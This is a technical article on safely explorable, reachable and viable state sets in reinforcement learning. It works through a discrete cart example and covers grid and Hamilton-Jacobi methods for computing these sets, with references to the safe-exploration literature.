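# Safely explorable and reachable state sets in reinforcement learning

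## What reachable, safe and explorable mean for a set of states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent's safely explorable set contains the states it can visit during learning without crossing a safety limit, when it can judge safety only from what it knows before each step. This set is usually smaller than the set of states the agent could physically reach. It is often also smaller than the set of states that are in fact harmless, because the agent cannot yet tell which states are harmless.

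A state is a full description of the agent's situation at one moment; for a car on a straight road, position and speed may be enough. An action is what the agent does next, such as braking. The transition function f takes the current state s and action a and gives the next state, s′ = f(s, a). If chance plays a part, f gives probabilities over next states, but the definitions below are simplest without it. A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The agent receives a numerical reward after each step and learns by adjusting its policy to increase the total reward.

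A designer who knew f and the rewards exactly could work out a good policy in advance. A reinforcement learner lacks some of that knowledge, so it has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and some of these may cause a collision. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) point out in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that a faithful simulator or a large store of recorded data removes this difficulty, since the agent can then fail without hurting anyone. Robots and cars seldom come with a simulator that good, so the agent learns on the machine itself. Much work on safe reinforcement learning requires only that the final policy be safe, whereas safe exploration requires every policy the agent runs during learning to be safe too.

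### The safety function and its sets

A safety function g gives each state s a numerical safety value g(s). A state satisfies the constraint when g(s) ≥ h, where h is the safety threshold.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, use the example of the Mars Science Laboratory, a rover that can climb slopes of at most 30 degrees. They divided a map of Mars into one-metre squares and defined the safety value of a move as the height of the square the rover leaves minus the height of the square it enters. A move satisfies the constraint if this value is at least −tan(25°) metres, about −0.47, which means the rover climbs no more than 47 centimetres over the metre. They used 25 degrees instead of 30 to leave a margin. Because the safety value belongs to a move and not to a place, they added an artificial state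 for every move. Any descent satisfies the constraint, so a rover can drive down into a crater without breaking it and then be unable to leave because every way out is too steep.

The constraint set collects all states that pass the test at this moment, whatever happens afterwards:

C = { s : g(s) ≥ h }

The other sets need the notion of a path, meaning a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … in which each state follows from the one before by some action, sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, aₖ). Write S₀ for the safe seed, the states the agent knows to be safe before it begins. The forward reachable set contains every state that some path from the seed leads to, with safety ignored:

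Forward(S₀) = { s : some path s₀, …, sₙ has s₀ ∈ S₀ and sₙ = s }

The safely reachable set keeps only those states that the agent can get to without leaving C on the way:

SafeReach(S₀) = { s : some path s₀, …, sₙ has s₀ ∈ S₀, sₙ = s, and g(sₖ) ≥ h for every k from 0 to n }

The safely reachable set can be smaller than the part of the forward reachable set that lies in C. For example, a flat plateau ringed by cliffs satisfies the constraint, and a rover that ignores the constraint on the way might reach it, but no path to it stays inside C.

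"Backward reachable set" has two uses, which Wetzlinger and Althoff (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*, set side by side. If the target T is a goal, the backward reachable set contains the states from which the agent can steer into it. If the target is the failure set F, which here means all states with g(s) < h, it contains the states from which the agent cannot avoid entering it:

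CanReach(T) = { s : some path from s enters T }

MustFail(F) = { s : every path from s enters F }

The definitions of CanReach and MustFail differ only in whether they use "some" or "every", but that difference makes it good for an agent to be in CanReach of its goal and bad for it to be in MustFail. Wetzlinger and Althoff also add disturbances, such as wind, that work against the agent's actions, so the steering has to succeed despite the worst disturbance.

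A small example in Mitchell's *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* illustrates MustFail. A point moves to the right at speed one, and the controller chooses only its vertical speed, between −1 and 1. An unsafe box ahead of it runs from 5 to 7 horizontally and from −2 to 2 vertically. A point at (4, 0) is still outside the box, but it is in MustFail because it will reach the front of the box in one unit of time. By then it can have moved up or down by at most one unit, and it needs to move more than two to avoid the box. The MustFail states outside the box form a triangle in front of it with the tip at (3, 0). If the box instead runs from −4 to 4 vertically, the tip moves back to (1, 0).

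Mitchell distinguishes the reach set, where the path is in the target at exactly a given time, from the reach tube, where it is in the target at some time up to then. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) makes the same distinction between exactly N steps and at most N. This matters for safety because a path can enter the unsafe box and leave it before the given time, and the reach set then misses the crash. Of the constructs Mitchell compares, only the backward reach tube can always be used to tell correctly whether some choice of actions keeps the system safe. CanReach and MustFail, as defined above, are tubes with no time limit.

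The viability kernel is the largest set of states from which some choice of actions keeps the constraint satisfied for ever:

V = { s : some endless path from s has g(sₖ) ≥ h for every k }

V is also called the maximal control-invariant set, because from every state in V at least one action leads to a state that is again in V. Without disturbances, V is the complement of MustFail(F) in the state space, as *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) also states. The doomed triangle shows why such a set is needed. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) makes the general point that a controller that only avoids failure at each step may reach a state where failure has become unavoidable.

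A returnable state, finally, is one from which the agent can get back to known safe ground without leaving C:

Return(S₀) = { s : some path from s stays in C and ends in S₀ }

If the agent can remain in its seed indefinitely, every returnable state is viable, because the agent can avoid failure by returning to the seed and staying there. But a viable state may not be returnable. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr, et al., 2019) shows this with a toy example of a spaceship hovering where gravity grows stronger near the ground. The example has five states, and state 5 is the crash. In state 4, the ship has not crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. From state 3, it can avoid a crash indefinitely but can never get back to states 1 and 2. The viability kernel is therefore {1, 2, 3}, but if the agent's seed is state 1, state 3 is not returnable.

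### The same words for different objects

Papers differ in what they mean by "safe set". *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) uses it for the states that satisfy the constraints now, and uses "feasible set" for the states that continue to satisfy them under a given policy. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) calls the first of these the "constraint set" and reserves "safe set" for the smaller set of states that remain safe under the limits of the control system. A state in Mitchell's triangle is therefore in the safe set under the 2026 paper's definition but not under the 2021 paper's.

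"Reachable" also has several meanings. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *CrossSafe*, use "backward reachable set" without qualification for the states from which failure is inevitable. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reachable objects are policies rather than states, and the learner can arrive at them from its initial safe policies through a series of safe updates. Mitchell (2020), in *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with (Almost) Analytic Solution*, complains that the generic term "reachability" is used for research on quite different problems, with no inputs, one input or two adversarial inputs. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, find the terminology of safe reinforcement learning "varying, often inconsistent".

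Sign conventions and notation also differ. Some authors write the constraint as h(x) ≤ 0, where h is the function rather than the threshold. Negating that function and setting the threshold to zero gives the form g(s) ≥ h.

### What an agent can explore if it knows the world, and if it does not

Suppose an agent knows both f and g. The states it can visit without ever being forced into failure are those it can reach safely and continue from safely, which form the set SafeReach(S₀) ∩ V. If it must also be able to return, the set is SafeReach(S₀) ∩ Return(S₀). *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) defines a version of this second set with a time limit, the "reachable returnable safe set". It contains every state on a path that starts in one safe set, ends in another (usually the same one) within time T, and satisfies the constraint throughout.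 Because the agent already knows f and g, such a set depends only on the world and the starting point.

Now suppose the agent knows f but not g, and can only take noisy measurements of g at the states it visits. It has to decide whether a state is safe before going there, which is possible only if measurements of g at some states give information about its value at others.

The simplest link is a Lipschitz constant, a number L that bounds how fast a function can change per unit of distance: |g(s) − g(s′)| ≤ L · d(s, s′), where d is the distance between the two states. Suppose the agent has measured g at s′ to be 3 units above the threshold, give or take 1, and L is half a unit per metre. Then g is at least 2 units above the threshold at s′ and needs at least four metres to fall that far, so every state within four metres satisfies the constraint, even if the agent has visited none of the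 others. If L were two units per metre, the radius would be only one metre. Somebody has to supply L, and if they set it too low, the guarantee is invalid. But some such assumption is unavoidable because, as Turchetta and colleagues note, no agent could be sure of any state it had not visited if g could jump without warning. Yang and colleagues prove a counterpart for unknown dynamics. The agent gathers data only inside its safe region, but the region can grow only if the model improves outside it, and continuity allows data from inside the region to improve the model outside.

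A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts an unknown function with a mean and an uncertainty at every point. Its main ingredient is a kernel k(s, s′), which expresses how closely the values at two states should resemble each other, normally more closely the nearer they are. After t measurements, listed in yₜ, the predicted mean is

μₜ(s) = kₜ(s)ᵀ (Kₜ + ν²I)⁻¹ yₜ

where kₜ(s) holds the kernel values between s and the measured states, Kₜ those among the measured states themselves, I is the identity matrix and ν² is the variance of the noise. The prediction is a weighted sum of the measurements. A companion formula gives the standard deviation σₜ(s), which is small near measured states and large far from them. The agent then forms an interval from μₜ(s) − √β·σₜ(s) to μₜ(s) + √β·σₜ(s) and treats s as safe only if the lower end is at or above h. The factor β sets the degree of caution,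 and a larger one means fewer accidents and slower progress. Prajapat and colleagues call the states whose lower end passes the pessimistic set and those whose upper end passes the optimistic set. With a suitable β the true constraint set lies between the two, with a probability chosen in advance, at all states and after any number of measurements. This holds on condition that g really is as smooth as the kernel supposes. A kernel that takes rough ground for smooth produces intervals that are too narrow.

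Turchetta and colleagues combine these tools into a definition of what an agent may visit. Suppose it knows g on a set S up to an error ε. It can certify the states

Certified(S) = S ∪ { s : some s′ ∈ S has g(s′) − ε − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h }

The agent may enter a certified state only if it can get there from S in one action and return to S along some path through certified states. It then takes new measurements from the enlarged set, certifies more states, and repeats. Starting from S₀, this process approaches a limit, which is the largest set any algorithm can hope to classify as safe, to accuracy ε, without visiting an unsafe state.

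The safely explorable set of an agent that has to learn therefore depends on S₀, L and ε as well as on f and g. Two identical rovers on the same terrain have different sets if they land in different places or if their designers assume different values of L. A wide strip of ground that clears the threshold by less than ε can permanently keep the agent from reaching anything beyond it, even though driving across would do no damage. The dynamics can also limit what the agent can safely explore. Prajapat and colleagues describe a pendulum that can only turn counter-clockwise, with an obstacle somewhere on its circle. The pendulum has to come close to the obstacle to learn where it is, and by then it cannot turn back.

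Yang and colleagues treat the case where f is unknown. Their agent has an uncertain model, which assigns a set of possible next states to each state and action. The agent may take an action only if every state in that set lies in the region where it can continue safely, so a more uncertain model gives a smaller region. They call the region the agent has when learning stops the explorable maximum feasible zone, and note that it can be smaller than the region an agent with a perfect model would have.

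### Where the ideas came from

Viability theory, the mathematics of systems that evolve under constraints, began in 1976, and Jean-Pierre Aubin set it out in a 1991 book. Control engineers use reachability analysis to prove that a system cannot enter an unsafe state. Turchetta and colleagues name two forerunners in reinforcement learning. Hans and colleagues relied on a backup policy in 2008, and Moldovan and Abbeel in 2012 allowed only policies that let the agent recover from any state it visits. The Gaussian-process method came from 2015 work by Sui and colleagues on optimisation, where the learner can test any point at any time. Turchetta and colleagues adapted it for agents that have to travel from one state to the next.

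These lines of work agree that the agent should respect the constraint while it learns, but they disagree about what else to require of a state. Turchetta, Prajapat and their colleagues require a safe way back, so the agent may not enter a state without one, even if it looks harmless. Heim and colleagues require only that the agent can avoid failure forever from that state, so the spaceship may sink to state 3. A third approach restricts policies instead of states. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, for example, the learner keeps a set of policies it has found to be safe and needs no list of permitted states.

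## The sets compared on a cart that must stop in time

A cart on a short straight track is simple enough that a reader can work out all of these sets by hand. Its state is a pair (p, v), where the position p is a whole number from −20 to 20 and the velocity v a whole number from −15 to 15. At each step the agent picks a whole number u from −2 to 2, and the state changes to

p′ = p + v, v′ = v + u

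At each step, the cart moves at its old velocity before the velocity changes, so a change of velocity affects the position only one step later. The equations and limits come from Yang and colleagues, who explored this cart with an agent that did not know the cart's dynamics. The agent here knows them. It always starts at rest in the middle of the track, so the safe seed is S₀ = {(0, 0)}.

The safety function is g(p, v) = min(20 − |p|, 15 − |v|), with threshold h = 0, so the constraint set C has 41 × 31 = 1,271 states. If the agent may ignore the walls at the two ends, it can reach all of them, so the forward reachable set rules out no state in C. The cart can even reach (20, 15), full speed at the right-hand wall, by first backing out to position −29 and then accelerating as hard as it can.

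### Room to stop

Suppose the cart is moving right at velocity v and the agent brakes as hard as possible. It travels v in the first step, v − 2 in the second, and so on until it is at rest. From v = 10 that makes 10 + 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 30, and from v = 7 it makes 7 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 16. In general the stopping distance is

D(v) = v(v + 2)/4 for even v

D(v) = ((v + 1)/2)² for odd v

Hard braking keeps the cart at least as far left as any other sequence of actions at every step before it stops, so if hard braking fails, no other sequence can keep the cart safe. A state with v ≥ 0 is therefore viable exactly when p + D(v) ≤ 20, and a state with v < 0 when p − D(|v|) ≥ −20. This leaves 41 − D(|v|) positions for each velocity, or none if D is above 40. The viability kernel V has 621 states, with 41 at rest and 290 moving in each direction.

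Textbook formulas for carts that move continuously give a shorter stopping distance. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) uses v²/(2u_max), where u_max is the strongest braking. Here that is v²/4, which gives 25 from velocity 10, but the cart needs 30 because it covers a whole step at its old velocity before each braking action takes effect. The state (−5, 10) passes the continuous test, since −5 + 25 = 20, but even under full braking the cart goes through 5, 13 and 19 to 23. The same gap appears in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, where Yang and colleagues simulate a car that brakes at up to 10 m/s² in steps of a tenth of a second. Their continuous formula gives 5 metres from a speed of 10 m/s, but adding up the distances from their step equations gives 5.5.

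Full braking from (20, −15) takes the cart through positions 5, −8 and −19 to −28 under the equations of Yang and colleagues, whose study supplied the cart, so no action is feasible in that state. Their description of it as a state with a single feasible action, u = 2, therefore also fails this test.

### Room to get up to speed

Viability concerns only what the cart can do next. Whether it can get into a state without leaving the track depends on how much room it had to accelerate. From rest at position q, the fastest way to an even velocity passes through (q, 2), (q + 2, 4), (q + 6, 6) and so on. The cart gains its first two units of velocity without moving, and by the time it has velocity v it has covered 2 + 4 + … + (v − 2). For odd v the sum is 1 + 3 + … + (v − 2). Either way the run-up is

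A(v) = D(v − 2) for v > 2, and A(v) = 0 for v ≤ 2

A run-up is a stop with time reversed. More generally, Mitchell proves that the forward reachable set of a system is the backward reachable set of the same system with time reversed, provided that the reversed system is well defined. On a continuous cart, the run-up and stopping distances would be equal. Here they differ by a shift of two units of velocity, because a braking cart makes its first move at v, while an accelerating cart that has reached v made its last move at v − 2.

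When moving right, the cart can have velocity v at position p only if the run-up fits between the left wall and p, which means p − A(v) ≥ −20. This condition is also sufficient, because the cart can move from the middle to any position on the track one unit at a time, stop there, and start its run-up. With the mirrored condition for negative velocities, the safely reachable set has 41 + 2 × 372 = 785 states.

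A state with v ≥ 0 meets both conditions when p lies between −20 + A(v) and 20 − D(v). The table gives the number of positions for each speed. Every row except the first counts twice, once for each direction.

| Speed | D | A | Viable | Safely reachable | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 40 | 41 | 40 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 39 | 41 | 39 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 37 | 40 | 36 |
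| 4 | 6 | 2 | 35 | 39 | 33 |
| 5 | 9 | 4 | 32 | 37 | 28 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 29 | 35 | 23 |
| 7 | 16 | 9 | 25 | 32 | 16 |
| 8 | 20 | 12 | 21 | 29 | 9 |
| 9 | 25 | 16 | 16 | 25 | 0 |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 11 | 21 | 0 |
| 11 | 36 | 25 | 5 | 16 | 0 |
| 12 | 42 | 30 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| 13 | 49 | 36 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 14 | 56 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 64 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All states | | | 621 | 785 | 489 |

The 489 states in the last column are the safely explorable set of an agent that knows the model. The cart can stop from speed 11 if it has nearly the whole track ahead of it, and it can reach speed 13 if it has nearly the whole track behind it. To explore safely, it needs room both to speed up and to stop, which limits it to speed 8. Reaching speed 9 and then stopping takes 41 units, and the track is 40 long.

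### A run that breaks no constraint until it is too late

Suppose the agent creeps to the left-hand wall, stops there, and then accelerates as hard as it can. The cart goes through

(−20, 2), (−18, 4), (−14, 6), (−8, 8), (0, 10), (10, 12)

and its next position is 22, off the track. All six states listed satisfy the constraint. An agent that checked only whether the next state was in C would have approved every step up to (10, 12), and at (10, 12) it would have found no action left to approve.

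The cart became unable to stop in time in the step out of (−8, 8), two states earlier than the end of that list might suggest. At (−8, 8) it needs 20 units to stop and has 28. Its next position is 0 whatever the agent does, but the agent chooses the next velocity. With u = 0 the cart arrives at (0, 8) and can brake through positions 8, 14 and 18 to stop exactly at 20. With u = 1 or u = 2 it arrives too fast to stop in time. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) calls such state-action pairs "critical" because the state is viable but the action leads out of the viability kernel.

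At (0, 10) the cart is in the middle of the track and its safety value is 5. Even if the agent brakes, the cart moves to 10, then 18, then 24, which is past the wall at 20. Accelerating would take it past the wall one step sooner. At (20, 0) the cart is against the wall and its safety value is 0, yet it can stay there forever. A high safety value therefore doesn't show that a state is viable. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* gives limited actuation as one reason why a state can be safe now and lead to a violation later, and here the limit of 2 on u is the only reason.

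An agent can avoid the mistake by looking further ahead. From a lost state, the cart can stay on the track for at most five steps. It does so from (−20, 12), for example, where hard braking takes it through −8, 2, 10, 16 and 20 before it leaves the track on the sixth step. A state is therefore viable if some plan keeps the cart on the track for six steps, so checking six steps is enough to tell whether this cart can stay on the track forever. In Yang and colleagues' braking example, the controller planned a fixed number of steps ahead and required only that the car not hit the obstacle within them. With a short horizon, it crashed from some states in which the car could still have stopped. With a longer horizon, more of those states became safe.

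The opposite case is a viable state that the cart cannot safely reach. At (−20, 8) the cart is moving away from the left-hand wall, and braking takes it through −12, −6 and −2 to rest at 0, the starting position. But one step earlier its velocity must have been at least 6, so it must have been at −26 or further left. The cart can therefore be in this state only if someone starts it there. Yang and colleagues allow the experimenter to start the cart in any state, so the largest set their agent could achieve is the viability kernel, which has 621 states rather than 489.

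### The picture

Such a system is usually drawn on a phase plane, with position on the horizontal axis and velocity on the vertical axis. The constraint set is a rectangle 41 squares wide and 31 high. In each step, the cart moves right in the upper half and left in the lower half, by as many squares as its speed, and it can also move up or down by at most two squares. The lower half is the upper half rotated by 180 degrees, so only the upper half needs working out.

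The stopping curve runs through the last viable position at each velocity. It starts at (20, 0) and moves left as velocity increases, through (18, 2), (14, 4), (8, 6), (0, 8) and (−10, 10) to (−16, 11). The viable states lie on it and to its left. The run-up curve runs through the first position at which the cart can have each velocity. It goes up the left-hand edge from (−20, 0) to (−20, 2) and then moves right, through (−18, 4), (−14, 6), (−8, 8), (0, 10) and (10, 12) to (16, 13). The safely reachable states lie on it and to its right. The fatal run in the last section follows this curve as far as (10, 12).

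The two curves cross just above velocity 8. Together with their mirror images they divide the rectangle into four kinds of state:

- The 489 states that are viable and safely reachable form a band around the line v = 0. It spans the whole track at rest and narrows to nine positions, from −8 to 0, at velocity 8.
- The 296 states that the cart can reach safely but is then bound to fail from lie to the right of the stopping curve in the upper half. They make up more than a third of the safely reachable set.
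- The 132 viable states that the cart cannot safely reach lie at the upper left and the lower right.
- The remaining 354 states, at the top and bottom, are neither viable nor safely reachable.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* has a similar picture of a car driving at a wall. The viability kernel is green, the states beyond the wall are red, and the states in which the car has not yet hit the wall but can no longer stop are purple. The picture has one wall and no starting state, so the stopping curve is enough to divide up the states. The run-up curve matters when the agent has a starting state and must reach all others by its own actions.

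### Which sets contain which

Some of the relations between these sets in the cart example hold for any system with known, deterministic dynamics. V and SafeReach(S₀) are both subsets of C by definition, provided the seed satisfies the constraint. Neither needs to contain the other, as the states (0, 10) and (−20, 8) show.

Returnable states are viable even if the agent cannot stay in its seed for ever, so long as every state in the seed is viable:

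S₀ ⊆ V implies Return(S₀) ⊆ V

This follows because a returnable state s has a path inside C to a state in S₀. That state is viable, so an endless path inside C continues from it, and joining the two paths shows that s is viable too. Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, state the same inclusion in terms of viability theory, which they apply to a model of the climate and the economy. *The method of characteristics revisited* calls the returnable set the "viable-capture basin".

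The converse fails, as the spaceship in state 3 shows. On the cart, though, Return(S₀) and V are the same 621 states, because the agent can brake to rest from any viable state and creep back to the middle. An agent that must be able to return may therefore explore the same 489 states as one that only has to avoid failure. Heim and colleagues note that the two kinds of set coincide when the viability kernel is ergodic, meaning that the system can get from any state in it to any other. The cart's kernel is not ergodic, since no other state leads safely to (−20, 8), but a way back to the seed from every viable state is enough for the sets to coincide.

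A similar argument shows that an agent never has to pass through a lost state to reach a viable one. If a path inside C ends in a viable state, every state along it is viable, because the agent can follow the rest of the path and then continue safely from its end. So the cart can reach each of the 489 states by passing only through others in that set. This matters for the method of Turchetta and colleagues, which enlarges the safe set one action at a time. With f and g fully known, that method would add states to the seed until it had all 489, then stop. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, build their safe set in the same way, because an agent can't use a state that satisfies the constraint if it has no safe route there and back.

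Yang and colleagues prove that the viability kernel also contains every state from which a given policy satisfies the constraint forever, though these states may make up very little of the kernel. A policy that never changes the cart's velocity keeps it on the track only if it starts at rest, which is true of 41 states. A policy that always brakes to a standstill keeps it on the track from all 621 states in the kernel.

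## Computing the sets on a grid and drawing them

Two short formulas give the cart's sets, but few systems have such formulas, so a computer usually has to find the sets. The common method lays a grid over the state space and repeatedly applies the transition function f to every grid point until the set stops changing. This requires knowing both f and the safety function g.

### Adding states and deleting states

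To compute the forward reachable set, a program starts with the safe seed and adds every state that one action leads to. It repeats this until a pass adds nothing new:

R₀ = S₀

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ { f(s, a) : s ∈ Rₖ and a is any action }

On the cart, the set grows from 1 state to 5, then 25, then 77. For the safely reachable set, the program adds a state only if it also lies in the constraint set C.

The unconstrained version needs a grid that extends beyond C, because some of the cart's run-ups start behind a wall. If the grid ended at the walls, the program would return the safely reachable set even without the constraint.

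For the viability kernel, the program starts with the whole constraint set and deletes every state from which no action leads to a remaining state:

K₀ = C

Kₖ₊₁ = { s ∈ Kₖ : f(s, a) ∈ Kₖ for some action a }

On the cart, the first pass deletes (10, 12) because every action from it leads off the track. The state (0, 10) lasts until the third pass. Full braking leads from it to (10, 8), which the second pass deletes, and then to (18, 6), which the first pass deletes because the cart is about to leave the track. The first six passes delete 240, 182, 132, 70, 22 and 4 states, and the seventh deletes none.

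*From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) describes this procedure as the Saint-Pierre algorithm. The program first computes and stores the successors of every grid point under every action. For the cart, this takes 1,271 × 5 = 6,355 entries. In higher dimensions the list soon becomes too large.

The returnable states need a third procedure, which works backwards from the seed and adds every state in C that has an action leading into the set. What happens if the programmer stops a computation early depends on whether the set grows or shrinks:

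| Set | Starts as | Each pass | If stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward reachable | Seed | Adds all successors | Too small |
| Safely reachable | Seed | Adds successors in C | Too small |
| Returnable | Seed | Adds states in C with an action into the set | Too small |
| Viability kernel | C | Deletes states with no action into the set | Too large |

A computed set is an inner approximation if it contains only states of the true set, and an outer approximation if it contains all of them. An agent that relies on an inner approximation of the kernel gives up some harmless states, but one that relies on an outer approximation may enter a state from which it cannot avoid violating the constraint. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) gives the general rule that the set left after k passes contains the states from which the system can satisfy the constraint for k more steps. This set always contains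 the kernel, so it is an outer approximation. After three passes on the cart, for example, 717 states remain, and 96 of them are outside the kernel. Any set in which the system can stay forever, such as the cart's 41 states at rest, is an inner approximation.

A forward computation cannot reliably find the states to avoid by collecting those that the system is bound to pass through. Mitchell gives a counterexample with the point that moves right at speed one towards an unsafe box, which extends from 5 to 7 horizontally and from −2 to 2 vertically. Suppose the point may start anywhere in a block from 0 to 2 horizontally and from −4 to 4 vertically. Whatever vertical speeds the controller fixes in advance, some starting point in the block will pass through (5.5, 0), which is inside the box, so the forward computation reports danger. Yet every starting point can miss the box, by moving up from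 the upper half of the block and down from the lower half. The results differ because the forward computation assumes that the speeds are fixed before the starting point is chosen, while the controller can choose them after seeing where it starts.

The same method can also miss a danger. If the block's height spans only −2 to 2 and the box extends from −4 to 4, the unavoidable states end at (4, 0), short of the box, even though a point that starts at (2, 0) cannot avoid the box.

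### A value for every state

Deleting states answers only yes or no. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, named after the type of equation it uses in continuous time, computes a number for every state instead. Let the margin m(s) = g(s) − h be the amount by which a state clears the threshold. The value V(s) is the worst margin the system will meet from s onwards if the agent acts as well as possible. It satisfies

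V(s) = min{ m(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }

The worst margin from a state onward is the lower of the present margin and the worst margin after the best action. V without a state in brackets still means the viability kernel, the set of states with V(s) ≥ 0.

To find V(s), a program sets V₀(s) = m(s) and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. At (0, 10) the cart's values are 5, 5, 2, −4, −8 and −10. The grid must include positions beyond the wall to produce the negative ones. The third update makes the value negative, and the third pass likewise deleted this state. The final value of −10 also measures how bad the failure will be, since even full braking takes the cart ten units past the wall.

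A positive value is the distance the cart can keep from the wall. From (0, 8) the cart can stop no earlier than the wall, so the value is 0, while from (−5, 8) it can stop five units short, so the value is 5. The states with a value of at least c form the viability kernel for a threshold raised by c, so a designer can add a safety margin without recomputing the values.

The starting guess matters because the equation has other solutions. If no margin on the grid is below −100, a function that equals −100 everywhere satisfies it, although it marks every state as lost. Starting from m avoids this. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) states more generally that the computation converges to the viability kernel if the starting guess overestimates which states are safe. Until the computation has converged, a state with a positive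 value may still turn out to be unsafe.

The method also covers returnable states. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, list five standard tasks that value functions can express, and one of them is to reach a target while staying inside a constraint. If r(s) is a function that is at least 0 on the seed and negative elsewhere, the corresponding equation in discrete time is

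U(s) = min{ m(s), max{ r(s), maxₐ U(f(s, a)) } }

and the returnable states are those with U(s) ≥ 0. This computation starts from the lower of m and r, and its values rise, so an unfinished result errs on the safe side.

### Continuous time and disturbances

Real vehicles move continuously, and wind or other traffic may push them towards failure. The value then depends on time as well, and satisfies a differential equation:

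∂V/∂t + min{ 0, maxₐ min_d ∇V · f(s, a, d) } = 0, with V(s, 0) = m(s)

Here f gives the velocity of the state rather than the next state, and d is the disturbance. The dot product of the gradient ∇V with f is the rate at which the value changes as the system moves. The agent chooses a to maximize this rate, and the worst-case disturbance d minimizes it. A program solves the equation backwards from time 0, and V(s, −T) is the worst margin over the next T units of time. The value falls as T grows if the highest rate the agent can guarantee is negative. If that rate is positive, the zero in the formula keeps the value from rising, because a later improvement doesn't change the smaller margin at the start.

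Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) give the classical account in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*. They let the disturbance respond to the agent's action at each instant, but not to future actions. They prefer to give the disturbance this slight advantage because it can only make the unsafe set larger. The method can be too pessimistic about an unknown constant, such as a vehicle's mass, because it allows the constant to jump at any moment.

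Their test case is a chase between two vehicles, in which a pursuer tries to get within a fixed distance of an evader. The pursuer acts as the disturbance. Only the relative position and heading matter, so three coordinates are enough. Differential game theory gives exact points on the boundary of the unsafe set for this problem, and they compared their result with about 240,000 of these points. The largest error was about one grid cell, and the average was less than 3% of a cell. They also ran about 1,600 examples with flight data from the Oakland air traffic control centre. The method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

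In *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) found that the central theorem of the 2005 paper lacks a condition. The velocities that the disturbance can produce must form a convex set, meaning that any velocity between two possible ones is also possible. In their counterexample, a point drifts towards an obstacle that is itself a single point. Its sideways speed is a + d, where the agent can choose any a from −1 to 1 but the disturbance can only choose d = −1 or d = 1. To keep the point on course, the disturbance has to cancel a exactly, and it cannot cancel a = 0. By switching quickly between −1 and 1, it can make the miss arbitrarily small, so the value is 0 and the starting state is unsafe according to the theorem, although the agent can always miss the obstacle.

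If the condition is added and a margin of exactly zero counts as failure, a state is safe when its value is above 0 and unsafe otherwise. The correction affects only states on the boundary, and Hirsch's team does not expect it to cause problems for practitioners.

### What a grid costs

A grid with n points on each of d axes has nᵈ points. With 100 points per axis, a two-dimensional grid has 10⁴ points, a three-dimensional one 10⁶ and a six-dimensional one 10¹². At four bytes per value, these grids take 40 kilobytes, 4 megabytes and 4 terabytes respectively. Halving the spacing in three dimensions gives eight times as many points, and because the time step has to shrink with the spacing, the computation grows about sixteenfold.

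In 2005, Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin could examine systems of up to three dimensions interactively, while four or five were slow but feasible. Graphics processors have since made the small cases very fast. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) solve the two-vehicle chase with 51 points per axis in about 9 milliseconds, so a robot could recompute its unsafe set about 100 times a second as conditions change. A four-dimensional chase takes 16 milliseconds with 31 points per axis and 0.22 seconds with 51. They note that computation still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If a grid of 10¹² points fitted into memory, solving it would take about nine hours at the speed of the 0.22-second case.

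Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, describe how to split certain models into smaller subsystems, solve each on its own grid and combine the results. This made it possible to compute sets for drone models with six and ten dimensions. For linear systems, Wetzlinger and Althoff avoid the grid by moving whole geometric shapes backwards in time, and the computation grows only polynomially with the dimension. Where neither method applies, neural networks can approximate V(s), but with weaker guarantees.

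Programmers seldom need to write their own solver. ToolboxLS, written in MATLAB, is the oldest of the packages that Weekly and Bayen list as still in use. Its helperOC add-on supplies ready-made vehicle models, and BEACLS is a C++ version that can use graphics processors. Weekly and Bayen use hj_reachability, a Python package from Stanford University, as their reference, and hj_reachability_torch is a simpler PyTorch counterpart. OptimizedDP generates fast code for ordinary multi-core processors.

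### Errors from the grid

The cart's sets are exact because every action leads from one grid point to another. In a continuous system the next state usually falls between grid points, so the program has to round or interpolate.

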